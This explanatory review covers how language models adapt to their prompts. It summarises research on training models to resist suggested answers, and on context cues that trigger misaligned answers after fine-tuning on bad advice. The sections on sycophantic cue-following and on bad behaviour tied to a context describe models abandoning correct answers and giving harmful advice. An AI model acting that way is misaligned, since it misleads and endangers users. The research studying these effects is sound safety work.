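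### Expectations set in training

One influential theory treats in-context adaptation as a guess about which task the prompt calls for. Training gives the model a prior probability for each task, and the examples in the prompt update it. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, mention the word "revert", which means "reply" in Indian English but usually means "undo" in text about programming. Suppose a model's training makes "undo" 99 times as likely as "reply", and each example in the prompt is four times as likely if "revert" means "reply" than if it means "undo". After *n* examples, the odds in favour of "reply" are 4ⁿ to 99. The probability of "reply" is 39% after three examples and 91% after five.

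The theory reaches its limit when a task has a prior probability of zero, because the same calculation shows that no number of examples can raise it. Tong and colleagues distinguish this problem from unfamiliar wording for a familiar task. One strange instruction, used consistently, puts the right task at a fixed disadvantage that enough examples can overcome. If each example comes with a different strange instruction, the disadvantage can grow as fast as the evidence. This result depends on an assumption about how the model treats wording it has never seen, which its training data alone cannot determine. Tong and colleagues suggest dividing a completely new task into familiar steps, although the errors in each step then add up.

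*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that in-context learning is efficient on familiar kinds of task but inherits the assumptions of the training data. The developing organisms in Walasek and colleagues' model similarly depended on their ancestors' history.

Examples also count for less if they resemble one another. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, derived a formula for this in a simplified model that learns a linear relationship from its prompt:

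effective number of examples = actual number × (1 + *ρ*)/(*k* + *ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the amount of noise and *k* measures how correlated the examples are (*k* = 1 if they are independent). With *ρ* = 0.1 and *k* = 2, 40 examples are worth only 21 independent ones. The formula applies when the question is independent of the examples. If the question is also correlated with them, that can help.

### Tasks unlike those in training

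*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models learn from material that was not in their training data. Experts wrote 500 long texts, such as the laws of a fictional country or the manual for an invented drone system, and 1,899 tasks based on them. Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. When the researchers removed the texts, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks, so nearly all of the success came from in-context adaptation.

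The low scores partly reflect strict marking. Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page states that a task counts as solved only if the answer meets all its criteria. Tasks have 16.6 criteria on average. A model that met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, would solve about 17% of such tasks. The models may therefore have learned much more from the texts than the headline figure indicates. Stronger models have also come out since.

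Still, the failures were systematic. Models averaged only 11.8% on tasks that required working out a pattern from data or a simulation instead of applying stated rules. Many errors came from ignoring the text, and some texts were written to contradict what the models had learned in training. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found a similar gap between inferring a structure and using it. Models scored about 40% on questions about words arranged in a four-by-four grid when they had to infer the grid from the prompt, but some scored over 75% when the prompt described it.

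So models can err in both directions, by neglecting a prompt they should use and by following one they should not.

### Training models to resist a suggested answer

Models often change their answer to B when a user writes "I believe the answer is B", even though this gives them no valid evidence. Consistency training is meant to prevent this by training the model to respond the same way with and without the cue. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four versions of this training on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

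Both models trained on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggested answer. The suggestion was correct in 239 cases, or about 20%. The four methods differ in what the model has to keep the same. For questions not used in training, the last two columns of the table show how often a wrong suggestion changed an answer the model would otherwise have got right.

| Method | What should stay the same with and without the cue | Gemma | Llama |
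|---|---|---|---|
| No consistency training | | 49% | 55% |
| BCT | The written answer | 12% | 35% |
| ACT | The model's internal activity | 24% | 24% |
| AttCT | Its attention to the words of the question | 26% | 27% |
| RMCT | How often it picks the suggested letter | 9% | 4% |

By this measure, all four methods worked. They helped less against five other kinds of cue, such as an earlier wrong answer in the conversation or a misleading argument. BCT made no difference to Llama's average on these cues, and made both models more likely to follow misleading arguments. Gemma's good result with RMCT is partly due to a bias towards answering D, which makes the model seem to resist suggestions of any other letter. After training, it answered D to 54% of questions that had no cue.

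### Did the models learn which cues to trust?

Earlier evaluations of these methods used only cues that named a wrong answer, so a model that ignored every suggestion, even correct ones, could pass. Gupta and colleagues therefore took questions that a model got wrong without a cue and suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. The table shows how often the model gave the suggested answer before and after training. The starting figures vary because each comparison uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

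| Method | Gemma, correct cue | Gemma, wrong cue | Llama, correct cue | Llama, wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the training weakened the cue's influence without teaching the models when the cue was right.

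Signal detection theory separates these two effects. In an invented example, a model follows 90% of helpful cues and 80% of misleading ones before training, and 35% and 20% afterwards. If following a helpful cue counts as a hit and following a misleading one counts as a false alarm, discriminability barely changes, from 0.44 to 0.46, while the criterion moves from −1.06 to 0.61. Training has made the model much less likely to follow either kind of cue, but hardly better at telling them apart.

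Whether that is an improvement depends on how reliable the cues are. Suppose this model meets 100 cues, and it gains a right answer for each correct cue it follows and loses one for each misleading cue it follows. Training reduces its net loss from 46 answers to 9 if only 20 of the cues are correct, but it reduces its net gain from 56 answers to 24 if 80 are correct. Outsiders can also deliberately make cues less reliable by planting misleading text where a model will read it, and they may benefit from the response, as some bacteria do when they mislead plants.

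In the real data, discriminability was low before training, at most about 0.26 (calculated from the table). This is not surprising, because the models did not know the answers to these questions and so had little basis for judging a suggestion. Discriminability rose notably only for Gemma with RMCT, to about 0.5, and by then that model rarely followed cues at all.

A model could still use cues selectively by following them only when it does not know the answer. Gupta and colleagues' second comparison, which is relevant here, is between helpful cues (correct cues on questions the model got wrong) and harmful cues (wrong cues on questions it got right). They would have called the training selective if the following of helpful cues had fallen at most half as much as the following of harmful cues. It fell 1.1 to 1.4 times as much in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, Llama with BCT, the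 ratio was 3.6 because the model still followed harmful cues almost as often as before. The models initially followed helpful cues more often, which left more room for a fall, but the proportional falls were also far from selective.

Gupta and colleagues had not planned either comparison in advance, but they had correctly predicted that every method would make the models follow helpful cues less in every training run.

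### Why the training was not selective

All four methods reward a model for ignoring the cue, because that is the simplest way to respond identically with and without it. BCT also trains the model towards the answer it gave without the cue, even when that answer is wrong. The training target contradicted a correct suggestion in 144 of 239 cases for Gemma and 114 for Llama.

Better training targets did not solve the problem. In one variant of BCT, the researchers corrected the model's wrong answers when the cue was right and dropped the other questions it had got wrong. In another, they shifted the targets towards the cue, as if it were probably correct. In both, the models kept more of their response to helpful cues, but also to harmful ones.

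The effect of training also depended on where the cue appeared. ACT and AttCT reduced harmful-cue following by over 90% when the cue came before the question, as in training, but by less than 10% when the same cue came at the end of the prompt. BCT made Llama follow cues at the end more often than before. The main exception was Llama with RMCT, where the reduction was 97% for cues at the front and 62% for cues at the end.

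The models also continued to process cues in much the same way. Earlier work had identified a few attention heads, small components of the model, that carry a cue's influence to the answer. When a trained model still followed a wrong cue, Gupta and colleagues reset these heads to their state without the cue. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The training evidently reduced the effect of this route without removing it.

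These results come from two small models that answered with a single letter without reasoning first. BCT and RMCT were designed for models that write out their reasoning, so they may work differently on those models. Larger models might also know enough to recognise more of the wrong suggestions.

### Spurious adaptation

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses "spurious adaptation" for cases where a model adapts to a feature that predicts the outcome in its training data but not elsewhere. The paper stresses that the error is in the direction of the adaptation rather than its amount. A larger or smaller model trained on the same data would rely on the same feature.

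This makes spurious adaptation different from overfitting, in which a model fits random noise because it has too few examples. More examples reduce overfitting, but they don't always fix spurious adaptation. Suppose a hospital scans all its sickest patients on one machine, and a model learns to diagnose illness from the machine's label. More scans from that hospital would only strengthen the rule. The developers would need scans from a hospital that uses its machines differently, or a training method that stops the model from relying on features whose meaning varies between hospitals. Goal misgeneralisation has a similar cause. The coin was always at the end of the training levels, so the model could not learn from them whether the goal was to reach the coin or the end.

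The position effect in Gupta and colleagues' study fits this account well. Every training cue came before the question, so more training questions of this kind could not have taught the models to resist cues elsewhere. When the researchers varied the cue's position during training, BCT also worked on cues at the end of the prompt in both models, although on Llama this halved its effect on cues at the front. The lack of selectivity fits less well, because the training data included both correct and wrong cues.

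### Bad behaviour tied to a context

Spurious adaptation can also hide harmful behaviour. Researchers have found that training a model on bad advice in one field can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Developers can reduce this by adding ordinary requests with good answers to the training data, but the problem returns when a prompt resembles the bad examples. Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, attribute this to a false association. For example, descriptions of a medical situation appear only with bad answers in the training data, so they become a cue for bad behaviour whatever the user then asks.

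Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad security, legal or medical advice, mixed with good answers to general requests. Without a cue, 2% to 6% of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise badly misaligned. Adding a cue, one sentence about a situation in the field of the bad advice, raised this to between 19% and 58%.

ContextLift breaks the association by copying such sentences from the training prompts and adding them to some of the general requests, without changing the good answers, so the model also sees the same context with good answers. To find out which part mattered, Mai and Kaczér also tried plain copies of the general requests and copies with sentences from everyday conversations. The table shows the share of misaligned answers when the question came with a cue.

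| Good examples added to the training data | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests only | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half replaced by plain copies of the rest | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Half replaced by copies with everyday context | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half replaced by copies with training context (ContextLift) | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Data that broke the association helped, while more of the same data did not, as Yao and colleagues' account predicts. Everyday sentences produced most of the improvement, so the model seems to have learned, in part, that a description before a request does not call for a bad answer, whatever the description is about.

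ContextLift does not make the model safe. When asked for advice in the field it was trained on, the model still gave misaligned answers at least 93% of the time. Mai and Kaczér count this as a success, because they wanted to contain the effects of training without undoing what the model had been trained to do. But a developer who does not know that the data are harmful would still get a model that gives bad medical advice. The method also covers only contexts that appear in the training prompts, and Mai and Kaczér tested it on a single model, with another model as the judge.

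### How far the comparison with plasticity holds

In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) compare a model's fixed weights to a genotype and its prompt to an environmental cue, such as the chemicals that make water fleas grow helmets. They tested whether the conditions that favour plasticity also favour in-context adaptation. In one task, a small model had to label a handwritten character as 0 or 1. The prompt always contained a labelled example of the same character, so the model could either copy that label or use the one stored in its weights. The researchers varied how often the label in the prompt was correct and how quickly the true labels changed during training. They then gave the models prompts whose labels conflicted with the stored ones to see which the models followed.

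The results largely matched evolutionary theory. Models relied on the prompt when the true labels changed often and the prompt was reliable, and generally relied on their weights when the labels were stable. Similarly, the algae that Leung and colleagues grew in less predictable conditions evolved weaker responses.

One result did not match biologists' expectation that organisms lose plasticity in a constant environment because maintaining it uses resources. When the prompt was always correct, models kept using it even if the labels never changed. In-context adaptation may not need resources to maintain, or memorising labels for 1,623 characters may have been too hard. The second explanation has some support, because with only 100 characters, models relied on their weights at first, though they later switched to the prompt.

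Ku and colleagues claim only that the two systems solve a similar problem, not that they work in the same way. A model's adaptation ends with its prompt, whereas a vole born with a thick coat cannot discard it if the winter is mild. In-context adaptation is therefore closer to behaviour than to growth. However, an animal may remember a mistake, while a model with fixed weights has no information about an earlier one unless the next prompt includes it.

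The comparison is weakest on fitness. An animal that ignored good cues along with bad ones would tend to leave fewer offspring. Consistency training has no equivalent penalty, because it rewards a model for giving the same answer whether or not that answer is right. Gupta and colleagues cite a different experiment that rewarded correct answers and used cues that were right half the time. Those models still performed well when the cue was right.
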